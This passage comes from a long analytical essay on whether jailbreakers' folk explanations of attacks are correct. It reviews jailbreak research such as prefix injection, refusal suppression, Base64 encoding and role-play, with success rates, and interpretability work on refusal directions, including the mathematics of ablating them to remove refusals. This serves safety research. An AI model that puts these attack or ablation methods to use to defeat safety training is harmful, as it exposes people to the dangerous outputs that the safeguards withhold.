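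Jailbreakers can also succeed without any theory, true or false. Yu and colleagues' automated system worked without one, and Tensor Trust players who copied attacks could have done the same. Trial and error keeps the prompts that work, so nobody has to identify which part of a prompt was effective. A jailbreaker's record therefore doesn't establish insight, because someone who had simply tried more prompts could have the same record as someone with a correct explanation.

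The sceptic's remaining premise is that people are bad judges of whether they understand a mechanism. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested this in a series of experiments that *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zipper or a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation. They then tried to answer a question that only someone who understood the mechanism could get right, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and later researchers have found it in experts as well as novices.

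The illusion is much weaker for other kinds of knowledge. Keil (2003) reports that people's ratings are well calibrated when they judge how well they know facts, stories or procedures. This suggests that jailbreakers judge accurately what they can get a model to do but overestimate how well they can explain why it works. One possible reason is that people use the same words to ask about both. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who is trying to pair a phone with a speaker and asks "How does this work?" The person is asking which buttons to press, not about short-range radio waves. When asked about the mechanism, people who can operate a device may answer the easier question of how to use it, and base their confidence on that answer. "How does this jailbreak work?" can likewise mean how to use it or why it succeeds.

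Jailbreakers have another source of false confidence, because they can ask the model to explain itself. Some already ask a model for advice on attacks, and they could easily ask why an attack succeeded. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that asking an AI questions can strengthen the illusion of depth, particularly when people assume that a source knows more than it does or mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. A model's fluent account of why it complied would be easy to mistake for a deep explanation.

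These findings don't settle anything about particular jailbreakers. The experiments concerned objects such as can openers, and a fall in self-ratings shows that people had overestimated their understanding, not that they had none. Researchers could run the same procedure on jailbreakers by asking them to rate their understanding of an attack, write out the steps from the prompt to the reply, and then predict the result of a change they hadn't tried. Participant 19, who claimed to understand nothing, would have no inflated rating to correct. The sceptic's argument therefore supports only the modest conclusion that a jailbreaker's success and confidence are both weak evidence that their explanation is correct, and that the explanation needs checking by other means.

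The usual objection to this position is that nobody can meet its standard. Interpretability researchers can't trace every step from a prompt to a refusal either. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, argues that scientific explanations are always incomplete, because nearly everything has several causes and each operates only under certain conditions. He uses the philosopher J. L. Mackie's definition of a cause as a necessary part of a sufficient set of conditions, though the part isn't sufficient alone and other sets would also have produced the effect. Many jailbreaks fit this definition. A fictional frame might do nothing alone and still be an essential part of one prompt that works, while a different prompt works without any fiction. Complete understanding would require knowing all the conditions and all the alternatives, and Heck says that only a being like Laplace's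 demon, which knows every variable in the system, could have it.

But the sceptic only needs to show that an explanation is false, which is different from showing that it is incomplete. Susie's theory is false because the thing she thinks annoys Joe doesn't annoy him at all. Heck recommends treating every explanation as provisional and exposing it to tests it could fail. For this he suggests formal models and preregistration, which means recording a prediction before collecting the data. A jailbreaker could easily preregister by writing down what a change to a prompt should do before sending it. The interviewees who kept no structured records had made it very hard to notice when they were wrong.

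### The case for partial knowledge on each side

The argument so far has assumed that there is only one thing to understand. The neuroscientist David Marr argued in the 1970s and early 1980s that an information-processing system needs explaining at three levels: the task it performs and why that task is the right one; the procedure it uses, including how it represents its inputs and outputs; and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. Knowledge at one level only loosely constrains the others, since many procedures can perform the same task. For a chat model, the three levels might be which requests it refuses, how it represents harm and turns that representation into a refusal, and which weights and components carry out that process. A person could know a lot about which requests the model refuses without knowing anything about its representations.

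The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work fluently with those who do it without being able to do it oneself. A good jailbreaker has contributory expertise in attacking models, and an interpretability researcher has it in measuring and changing activations. Either might be able to discuss the other's field fluently, and Inie and colleagues' interviewees already included people involved in both. So a jailbreaker who speaks convincingly about "refusal circuits" may have learned the language without being able to test what it describes, and the same is true of a researcher who speaks convincingly about persuasion.

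The idea that jailbreakers and researchers each hold part of the truth is another reconstruction, since Marr, Collins and Evans were not discussing jailbreaks. Its best example is an explanation of jailbreaks that treats the model as a black box. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) complained that, despite all the attacks in circulation, "a conceptual understanding of this phenomenon remains lacking". Without access to the weights or activations of the models they tested, they reasoned from how developers train chat models and proposed two ways in which safety training fails.

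Wei and colleagues call one of these failure modes competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims can conflict. An attacker can write a prompt that forces the model to choose between a harmful answer and a reply that its other training strongly discourages. One family of attacks tells the model to begin its reply with an agreeable opening. Wei and colleagues explain the effect in two stages. First, the model complies because the request for an opening is harmless and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. The opening then makes a refusal unlikely, because the probability of each new token depends partly on the opening, and cheerful agreement hardly ever leads straight into a refusal in the web text used for pretraining. Another family forbids the usual phrases of refusal, which makes the model more likely to start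 an answer, and an answer tends to continue once started.

Mismatched generalisation, the other failure, arises because pretraining uses far more text, and more varied text, than safety training does. A model can therefore acquire abilities that its safety training didn't cover. For example, large models seem to have learned from the web to read Base64, a standard encoding that turns data into strings of ordinary characters. Safety training probably contains few or no harmful requests in Base64, so a model may understand such a request and answer it without triggering the refusal behaviour it learned. The same could happen with rare output formats, or with a harmful request buried among many unrelated ones.

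Neither explanation mentions attention heads or directions in the residual stream, but both have testable consequences. Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods, most of them built on these two ideas, on 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, and labelled the replies by hand. GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to 22% of the requests when the attack dictated an agreeable opening, and to 6% when the dictated opening was just a greeting. Forbidding refusal phrases worked on 25%, and reversing those rules to encourage apology worked on none. These comparisons test what-if questions of Woodward's kind, with controls that most jailbreakers never ran. However, each percentage rests on only 32 requests, and the dictated opening never worked on Claude v1.3, Anthropic's model at the time. The theory gives a reason such an attack could succeed but doesn't indicate which models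 will resist it.

The results for Base64 fit the other hypothesis. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the three models tested, usually couldn't make sense of the encoded requests, and 91% of its replies were too unclear to classify. GPT-4 understood them better and answered 34%. Its greater ability created a new weakness, as we would expect if abilities generalize further than safety training does. Wei and colleagues conclude that making models larger will not solve the problem and may make it worse. They add that scale can't resolve competing objectives either, because the conflict is part of what the training rewards. The RLHF formula includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, GPT-4's predecessor, also included a term for predicting pretraining text. The trade-off therefore remains even during safety training. This is a good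 reason to expect some conflict, but it doesn't show that any given jailbreak exploits it.

The study allows only a narrow comparison of theory and craft, because its only samples of craft are four of the most popular prompts from a sharing site, and pasting a prompt doesn't show what a skilled person can do. On a further 317 requests that the researchers had not looked at while designing attacks, the best popular prompt, which used role-play, succeeded 86% of the time against GPT-4. That was nearly as good as two attacks that combined several of the researchers' own ideas, which succeeded 86% and 93% of the time. Against Claude v1.3, the role-play prompt never worked, apparently because Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful role-play, but the two combined attacks still succeeded on 87% and 89% of requests. The researchers had used a general idea of why safety training fails to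 find attacks that a developer's response to one popular technique didn't cover.

| Attack, on 317 requests | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Popular role-play prompt | 86% | 0% |
| Combination of several simple attacks | 86% | 89% |
| Larger combination | 93% | 87% |

Wei and colleagues wrote that they could offer only "indirect confirmation" of their explanations because they couldn't see the models' internals. They left open whether anyone could interpret the results of safety training mechanistically. More than one internal mechanism could produce each result. An encoded request might succeed because the model never represents it as harmful, or because the model represents the harm but nothing connects that representation to a refusal. A cheerful opening might make refusal an unlikely continuation, or it might put the model into a character that doesn't refuse. Competing objectives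 and mismatched generalisation explain how training leaves room for jailbreaks, but not what happens in the network when an attack succeeds.

Later papers have not always been as cautious. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey of attacks on models that handle images as well as text, presents the two failures as the mechanisms underlying jailbreaks. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) goes back to calling them "a prominent hypothesis" and says researchers still don't understand well enough why safeguards fail. It tries to make the hypothesis more precise by looking at which domains of language each stage of training covers.

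The definitions of competing objectives and mismatched generalisation have also become looser, so they cover more attacks and rule out less. For Wei and colleagues, competing objectives centrally involved the pull of pretraining and of following instructions. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes the conflict as one between being helpful and being safe, and gives the example of a harmful request with an educational excuse. That example would fit the misperception claim just as well, because the excuse might make the request look harmless to the model and leave no conflict. The same paper aims to confirm mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that a model can resist one at a time. A successful combination may have taken the model beyond its safety training, but Wei and colleagues' best combinations drew on both failures, so we can't tell from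 a success which one was responsible.

Jailbreakers make claims about more than which prompts work. When they say that a model was distracted or believed the user's turn was over, they are describing the same internal processes that researchers study, and their account can contradict the researchers'. Dividing knowledge by level is therefore open to the objection that it treats both groups as right even when they disagree. The reply is that the division should apply to claims rather than people. "Fictional requests succeed more often on this model" is a claim about behaviour, and a jailbreaker may know better than anyone whether it is true. "They succeed because the model no longer represents the request as harmful" is a claim about the model's internal procedure, and it has to be judged on internal evidence, whoever makes it. This view credits jailbreakers only with the part of their explanations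 that their own experiments could test.

### Four points of dispute

The three positions differ on whether folk explanations name real causes. If they usually did, the sceptic's case would be much weaker, because Susie would be the exception. A defender of the skill can accept some errors about the model's interior as long as jailbreakers are right about what would happen if a prompt were changed. Someone who divides knowledge by level expects jailbreakers to be mostly right about which features of a prompt matter and less reliable about why. In each case, the test is an intervention that meets Woodward's conditions.

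If nobody knows the complete mechanism of refusal, a sceptic can't fault jailbreakers merely for not knowing it. Gaps in the mechanistic account also make it harder to refute jailbreakers' folk explanations. When researchers look for the mechanism that an explanation describes and don't find it, the explanation may be false, or it may concern a part of the mechanism they haven't yet identified. It is much stronger evidence against the explanation if researchers change the supposed cause and compliance stays the same.

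Prediction can test understanding even when people disagree about mechanisms. Someone who understands why an attack works should be able to predict what will happen with a new model, a new kind of request or a changed prompt better than someone who has only collected successes and must rely on similar past cases. In 2023, Wei and colleagues suggested that models would come to follow ciphers that GPT-4 couldn't yet handle reliably, and that each new ability would give attackers another opening. Ciphers predominate in the 2026 collection of jailbreaks, which fits that forecast better than Participant 28's expectation that ambiguity would last longest, but two forecasts are far too few to rank the kinds of knowledge behind them.

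Repair matters most in practice, because developers pay red-teamers in the hope of fixing what they find. An explanation that identifies a real cause should indicate what to change and which related attacks the change will stop. Anthropic apparently trained Claude v1.3 against role-play prompts. This stopped those prompts but left the model open to most of the others, and it even refused a harmless request placed inside a role-play prompt. The repair seems to have targeted the form of the attack. Even a successful repair doesn't prove understanding, since a developer can find one by trial and error, just as a jailbreaker can find an attack.

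## The refusal direction and the corrections to it

We can say that jailbreakers misunderstand refusal only if we have an account of it to compare with theirs. The best candidate is the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. When they removed this one direction from a model's activations, the model stopped refusing most harmful requests. The result has held up, but later experiments have found other directions that also control refusal, kinds of refusal that persist after the removal, and models on which the removal works less well.

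Before finding the direction, the team had been looking for a refusal circuit, a particular set of attention heads and neurons (the individual units of an MLP) that turns a harmful request into a refusal. They traced a rough circuit using patching and similar methods, but learned little from it about how refusal works. So instead of asking which components write to the residual stream, they looked at what the components had written.

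### Finding the direction and removing it

The method starts by averaging activations over 128 harmful instructions and, separately, over 128 harmless ones. Suppose the residual stream had two coordinates instead of thousands, and at some layer and token the harmful instructions averaged (7, 1) and the harmless ones (4, −3). The difference $\mathbf{r}$ is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the unit vector $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ = (0.6, 0.8). A request's reading, $\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{x}$, is how far its activation $\mathbf{x}$ lies along this direction. The reading is 5 for the harmful average and 0 for the harmless one.

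Arditi and colleagues compared candidate vectors from different layers and tokens. They looked for one whose removal made the model answer harmful instructions and whose addition made it refuse harmless ones, with as little other change in behaviour as possible.

Now take a harmful request at $\mathbf{x}$ = (5, 5). Its reading is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, so ablation subtracts seven lengths of $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$:

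$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}(\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{x}) = (5,5) - 7\,(0.6,\,0.8) = (5,5) - (4.2,\,5.6) = (0.8,\,-0.6)$$

The new point has a reading of 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, like the average harmless request. The ablation preserves information at right angles to $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$. For instance, the request's reading along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) is 1 both before and after the ablation.

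Ablation has an advantage over subtracting a fixed amount of the direction from every activation, because it doesn't move activations whose reading is already zero, such as the harmless request at (4, −3). Subtracting $7\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ would move the harmful request to the same place as ablation did, but it would also push the harmless one to (−0.2, −8.6), well away from where such requests normally lie. In real models, too, the reading is close to zero for most harmless prompts and strongly positive for harmful ones, which led the team to try ablation.

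To add the direction, the researchers add the full vector $\mathbf{r}$ at every token, at the layer where they found it. In the example, this moves a harmless request from (4, −3) to (7, 1), the position of the average harmful instruction. If refusal depends on the reading along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, the model should now refuse a request it would otherwise have answered.

### What happened in 13 models

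Arditi and colleagues tried this on 13 open chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They gave each model 100 harmful instructions in ten categories, from disinformation to physical harm. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them, and the models with the direction ablated answered most. When the researchers added the direction, the models refused harmless instructions. The researchers had expected this because earlier work had increased refusals by adding a vector. The new result was that they could reliably remove refusals while the model still wrote coherent answers.

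The Llama 2 models were a partial exception, because ablation had much less effect on them when the prompt included the developer's default system prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful answers. This may be because a refusal based on instructions in the prompt depends less on the refusal direction than one learned in training.

The team also gave the altered models standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and most scores hardly changed. The altered models did consistently worse, however, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Arditi and colleagues point out that its topics include conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss. A good score may therefore depend partly on the same caution that the ablation removed.

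These are interventions of the kind that Woodward's theory requires, and they show that refusal in these models depends on the direction. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that much of the mechanism remains unexplained. Nobody knew how a model computes the direction from the words of a request, or how later layers turn it into the words of a refusal. The team call it the refusal direction for convenience and say that it might represent harm, danger or something that people have no concept for. Zhao and colleagues' discovery of a separate harmfulness direction makes it more important to find out what the refusal direction represents. Arditi's team also accept that averaging may not be the best way to find the direction, and that future models might work differently.

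Like a good jailbreaker, the researchers could reliably stop a model from refusing without being able to explain fully why it had refused. But they also knew of an internal change that is enough to stop the refusal while the prompt stays the same, and a jailbreaker can't learn that from a conversation.

Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, later wrote that the paper's influence had surprised him, because he had thought it "standard wisdom" that most concepts correspond to single directions, and the direction had been a fallback after the attempt to understand the circuit. He now thinks people noticed the paper because the application was compelling and hard to fake, and because many of them had never come across the idea that a concept could be a direction. The finding also lets people remove most refusals from open-weight models. Nanda hadn't expected much demand for this because cheap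 retraining could already do it.

Nanda's reason for being unimpressed, that almost any concept has a direction, matters for the barrier claim. If he is right, finding a direction for refusal doesn't show that safety training built refusal as a separate part of the model. Evidence for that has to come from how little else changes when the direction is removed.

### Many directions that work

Averaging gives one direction for each layer and token, so it can't show whether other directions would have worked as well. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation. They started with a random vector and adjusted it repeatedly until adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it made the model answer harmful prompts without changing its replies to harmless ones.

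They tested the method on models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Ablating the optimised directions bypassed refusal about as well as ablating the averaged ones, and did less damage. Ablating the averaged direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA from 61.1 to 52.8, while the optimised one lowered it only to 56.7. Across seven models, the optimised directions reduced this loss by 40% on average. So part of the damage from ablation comes from choosing the direction imprecisely. The rest may occur because refusal shares something with the ability TruthfulQA measures, or because a better direction hasn't been found yet.

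Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. They call such a region a concept cone and define it as

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \left\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\,\mathbf{b}_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\right\}\setminus\{\mathbf{0}\}$$

where the vectors $\mathbf{b}_1,\dots,\mathbf{b}_N$ are at right angles to one another and the numbers $\lambda_i$ say how much of each to include. On a map, if north and east both control refusal and so does everything between them, they form a cone with two dimensions. South and west are outside it, because the $\lambda_i$ can't be negative. Adding the reverse of a refusal direction would work against refusal.

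To test a cone, the researchers drew 256 directions from it and ablated each one in turn. They found working cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although more directions failed as dimensions were added. In the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported larger cones. One likely reason is that their residual streams are larger, with 5,120 coordinates in the 14-billion-parameter model compared with 1,536 in the smallest one.

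The directions in a cone are also not interchangeable. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers drew several directions from a four-dimensional cone and kept the one that worked best on each prompt. They compared this with generating the same number of replies using a single direction and keeping the best reply. Using several directions succeeded more often when the number of attempts was small, which suggests that different directions affect the refusal of different prompts.

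That doesn't yet show that the model has more than one mechanism, because two directions might affect the same process even if they are perpendicular. In the two-dimensional example, ablating (0.6, 0.8) left the reading along (0.8, −0.6) unchanged, and the same holds for any pair of perpendicular directions where the ablation takes place. But later layers then combine and transform the activations. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the averaged one, and when they ablated either direction, the other became weaker in later layers.

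They therefore set a stricter test, calling two directions representationally independent if ablating either one doesn't change how strongly the other shows up in the activations at any layer. They searched for directions that met this condition and still found several that controlled refusal, each independent of the averaged direction and of the others. Each new direction tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, however, ablating more of them at once got past more refusals, and ablating four together got past more than ablating the averaged direction did. Ablating several averaged directions from different layers brought no such gain. Adding more independent directions should not have helped so much if they all acted on a single process.

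An optimiser might still find directions that disrupt refusal when a researcher interferes with them but play no part in the model's ordinary behaviour. The researchers therefore tested whether any input could affect one of the independent directions, using an automated search for adversarial suffixes with suppressing that direction as one of its goals. The search found suffixes that made the direction much weaker, and these jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. Text can therefore suppress this direction, but the experiment doesn't establish whether attacks written by people do so, because the search was designed to target it.

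The main limitation noted in the paper is that the researchers optimised every direction for the same target responses, which they had produced with the help of the averaged direction. The search may therefore have missed mechanisms that work quite differently, so the number of directions is uncertain. But the gain from ablating several independent directions is good evidence that there is more than one.

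### Eleven kinds of refusal

All of these experiments treat refusal as a response to harmful requests, but a model may also decline for other reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) uses 11 categories of refusal, taken from four datasets. Several involve harmful or inappropriate content. The others include questions that are unclear or leave out something essential, requests beyond the model's abilities, questions that treat the model as a person (such as what it had for breakfast), and harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

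For each category, they used Arditi and colleagues' method to compute a direction from 32 prompts that call for a refusal or tend to draw one and 32 ordinary prompts. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, typical pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and several scored close to 0. These refusals therefore do not all share one direction, though the directions for harmful content were more similar to one another than to those for unclear or impossible requests.

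The differences nearly disappeared when Joad and colleagues used the directions to steer the model. They chose 100 harmful and 100 harmless test prompts so that the model normally refused exactly half of each group. Adding any of the 11 directions raised refusals in both groups together, to nearly 100% at the strengths they report. Even a direction computed from vague questions made the model refuse harmful requests. They compare the effect to a single control knob. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused, such as by citing a policy, asking for missing information, or gently changing the subject.

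Ablating the safety direction eliminated most refusals of harmful requests and nearly all refusals of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. But the models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests that were unclear, were beyond their abilities, or treated them as human. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reduced refusals of every kind.

Given the limits of steering, similar results from 11 different directions don't show that the model normally refuses through a single mechanism. Ablation is more informative here, because if the model still refuses after a direction is removed, the refusal can't have depended on that direction alone. Even so, Joad and colleagues say they are testing whether the directions are relevant to refusal, and they don't claim to establish that the model normally uses them to refuse.

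Joad and colleagues looked for what the 11 categories have in common using sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that break an activation down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each category, they selected the features that were active much more often when the model correctly refused than when it correctly complied. A sizeable group of features appeared across many categories, and they call this group a reusable core. Other features were specific to particular subjects or styles of refusal. Steering with a set of ten of a category's features had much the same effect as steering with its direction. Random sets of features served as a control.

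The shared core of features helps explain why a crude intervention could seem to control refusal completely. Each of the 11 directions includes some of these features, so adding any of the directions strengthens the general tendency to refuse. The features were measured only at the token just before the reply, so features that represent the request earlier in the prompt could be organised differently.

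### Models that reason before they answer

The models in the 2024 experiments start their reply straight after the prompt. Many newer models first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, which can run to many sentences. The decision to refuse could come before the reasoning, during it or at the end. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) investigated this in four open models. Three had learned to reason by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a larger one. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, had learned through reinforcement learning and was explicitly trained to reason about safety policies.

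For each of 1,946 prompts, the researchers had the models write five chains of thought and then five answers from each chain. A separate evaluator scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full and specific compliance. Answers from the same chain agreed with one another much more closely than answers that shared only the prompt. With GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was almost certain once the chain was fixed. Since the prompt was the same each time, the text of the chain must have made the difference, so the models had not always decided before they began to reason.

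The researchers then picked 32 prompts per model on which the outcome depended heavily on the chain of thought, and looked for the sentence that determined it. In a distilled version of Llama 8B, the outcome was often fixed after the opening sentence. For one request, the model refused in all 15 continuations of one opening, while another opening with almost the same meaning led to an average compliance score of 0.98. The same openings had broadly similar effects on a second model distilled from the same teacher, which suggests that both learned the association by imitation. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was determined more gradually. Yamaguchi and colleagues suspect that distillation taught the smaller models to produce text that looks like deliberation but only partly functions as it, though the models also differ in size.

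Yamaguchi and colleagues also repeated the ablation. It increased harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original value. They conclude that refusal in these models is "not as cleanly separable" from general abilities. That may be too strong, because Wollschläger and colleagues did less harm when they chose their directions more carefully, and a better direction might do less harm in reasoning models too. Until someone looks for one, the 5% to 30% drop is better read as damage from this method than as a measure of how entangled refusal is with general abilities.

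Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the effect of the activations from that of the written reasoning. They used the same distilled version of Llama 8B and 100 harmful instructions that it always refused. They steered the model away from refusal and varied what happened to the chain of thought:

| Steering away from refusal | Chain of thought | Requests answered |
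|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, held fixed | 39% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Written afresh under steering | 94% |
| No | Copied from the steered run | 48% |

With the original chain in place, steering reversed only 39% of refusals. Removing the chain raised this to 70%, so the written reasoning had been helping to maintain the refusal. When the model could write a new chain under steering, it answered 94% of the requests. With steering turned off and only the text it had written under steering provided, it still answered 48%. Refusal in this model therefore depends on both the activations and the written text.

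Yang and colleagues contrast their 39% with the much higher success that Arditi and colleagues reported, but they steered at a single layer, while Arditi and colleagues ablated at every layer. This difference doesn't affect the comparisons within the table. However, removing the chain of thought puts a reasoning model in an unfamiliar situation, which might itself weaken refusal, and all the results come from one small model. Yang and colleagues noticed that the original chains emphasised ethical objections and the steered ones left them out, but they did not test whether those sentences were responsible for the refusals.

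A jailbreaker can't see the processes that cause a refusal in an ordinary chat model. With an open reasoning model, they can read the chain of thought, which the experiments show is one of the causes of the outcome. But openings of the chain with nearly the same meaning can lead to opposite results, so a jailbreaker who went by meaning would often guess wrong. Developers of closed models also don't release the unaltered reasoning.

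### Is refusal a barrier?

Researchers still disagree about how refusal works, including how many mechanisms are involved, so there is no settled account that jailbreakers could be ignorant of. But some facts are well supported, and a folk explanation could contradict them. These facts are enough to judge the barrier claim.

If safety is a wall, a researcher should be able to remove it without harming the rest of the model. Ablating one direction among thousands comes close to doing this in chat models that answer immediately. Participant 02 first used the phrase "ethics layer", then corrected himself and said refusal was "baked" in. If it were baked in, removing it should have done much more damage to the model, so his first description was the better prediction on this point.

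The direction is a pattern in the output of many components, not a layer or any other single part of the network, which is why the researchers ablate it at every layer and token. Their original search for the components responsible produced only a rough outline. Preliminary work by Arditi's team suggests that safety training didn't create the direction. They found that base models already have something like it, which responds to harmful content, and that safety training seems to connect it to refusal. If that is right, developers built less than the image of a wall suggests, because they gave the model a new response to something it could already recognise.

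The barrier claim can be reconciled with Wollschläger and colleagues' independent directions, because a barrier may have several parts. It is harder to reconcile with Joad and colleagues' shared core. Some of the features that are active when a model refuses to help with a crime are also active when it asks a user to clarify a question. At least part of the supposed barrier against harm is therefore a general mechanism for not doing what the user asked, and an attacker who gets past it has not necessarily defeated anything specific to safety.

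Reasoning models fit the claim least well. Their refusals depend partly on text they write as they go, and trying to remove refusal has so far damaged their other abilities more than it has in other models. The metaphor was probably closer to the truth for the kind of model Inie and colleagues' interviewees were attacking in 2022, which answered without a chain of thought. This is an inference from open models, because no outside researcher has been able to run these experiments on ChatGPT.

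The barrier claim is therefore about half right on the point with the best evidence. Refusal is easy to separate from most of what a chat model can do, as the metaphor implies, but it is not a distinct part that safety training placed in front of the model's abilities. The claim also predicts how jailbreaks get past the barrier. Ablation can't test that prediction, because the researcher removes the direction directly and the prompt contains no attack. Testing it requires measuring how particular attacks change the activations.

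## Whether folk explanations of role-play and persuasion name the real cause

A jailbreaker who puts a harmful request inside a story, or argues for it, can explain a success in at least two ways. One is that the request now looks harmless to the model. The other is that the model is following the rules of a character or a fiction, and may still represent the request as harmful. To tell these apart, researchers need to measure whether the model represents the request as harmful separately from whether it refuses. The refusal direction doesn't separate the two, because it is computed by comparing harmful requests, which models mostly refuse, with harmless ones, which they mostly answer.

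### Separating harm from refusal

Zhao and colleagues first found that three chat models refused fewer harmful requests when the chat template tokens after the user's text were deleted. The refusal rate fell from 100% to 85% in Llama 2 7B, from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 8B and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2 7B. The models processed the whole request in both cases, so the template tokens must have been helping to turn it into a refusal. This raised the question of what the models represent at the last token of the request, just before the template tokens.

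To find out, the researchers used the models' mistakes. At each layer they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused, and did the same for harmless requests that it answered. They then took harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused, and measured which average each was closer to:

$$s = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

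Here $h$ is the activation for one request, each $\mu$ is an average, and $\cos$ is cosine similarity. A positive score places the request with the refused harmful ones. A harmful request that the model answered should score above zero if the activations are organised by harm, and below zero if they are organised by refusal.

In all three models, the requests that the model wrongly answered or refused mostly grouped by whether they were harmful when measured at the end of the request, and by whether the model refused them when measured at the end of the template. So a model can answer a request it represents as harmful, and refuse one it represents as harmless.

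This grouping is only a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues used it to derive directions they could add to the model. They found a harmfulness direction by subtracting the averages at the last token of the request, and a refusal direction by subtracting them at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time at its best layer, and the refusal direction 100%. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction was much weaker than the refusal direction. Since both directions can cause refusals, refusals alone can't establish that the directions have different functions.

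The researchers therefore designed a task in which harm and refusal call for opposite answers. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Given a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, a model normally says "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

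The refusal direction influenced the answers somewhat, since subtracting it on harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly". It may carry a general leaning towards yes or no, whatever the question. That would fit Joad and colleagues' finding that very different kinds of refusal share a core of features. This doesn't undermine the main result that changing the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgment of a request, while changing the refusal direction mostly doesn't. The misperception claim can now be tested, because a jailbreak that disguises harm should lower the harmfulness score, while one that works in some other way need not.

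### Persuasion sometimes hides the harm

Zhao and colleagues measured both scores, averaged over the layers, on prompts that had successfully jailbroken each model. These prompts used persuasive rewordings, ready-made templates (which can mix role-play with other techniques) or adversarial suffixes. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks that still scored on the harmful side at the end of the user's text.

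| Model | Persuasion | Templates | Adversarial suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.0% | 100% | 91.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 75.0% | 53.5% | 100% |

With most templates and nearly all suffixes, the model still represented the request as harmful, and the attack generally worked by weakening the refusal signal. A jailbreaker who said that these attacks made the request seem innocent would usually be wrong. Qwen2 is the exception, because almost half of the successful templates moved the request to the harmless side. The score also classified as harmless between 79% and 100% of the harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, so it was not simply labelling everything harmful.

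Llama 2 represented more than half of the successful persuasive prompts as harmless. The share was about a third for Llama 3 and a quarter for Qwen2. In the remaining cases, the model complied with a request that it represented as harmful. People can respond to an argument by coming to see an act as innocent or by accepting a reason to do it anyway, and the activations are consistent with both. These figures pool several persuasion techniques, so they don't show that flattery or guilt has an effect of its own.

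The baseline is also a problem. The models accept some harmful requests without any attack, and only 94%, 59% and 55% of these fell on the harmful side, in the same order as the table. On Llama 3 and Qwen2, persuasive prompts therefore fell on the harmful side more often than plain requests that the models had accepted. The two sets contain different requests, so the comparison is rough, but only Llama 2 gives a clear sign that persuasion lowered the score. The dividing line is also uncertain, since Zhao and colleagues set it at zero for convenience and say that the true boundary may lie elsewhere.

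A persuasion attack also rewrites the request, and the new version may ask for something milder. If so, the model's representation of it as less harmful would be accurate. The comparison would be more convincing if the researchers had checked that both versions ask for equally dangerous help. Even then, it would show only a correlation. To show that hiding the harm causes compliance, someone would have to add the harmfulness direction back to a persuasive prompt and find that the model refuses again.

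The misperception claim describes a minority of successful persuasion attacks on two of the three models. It is a reasonable guess about any one success, but it does not explain well why persuasion works in general.

### What role-play changes inside the model

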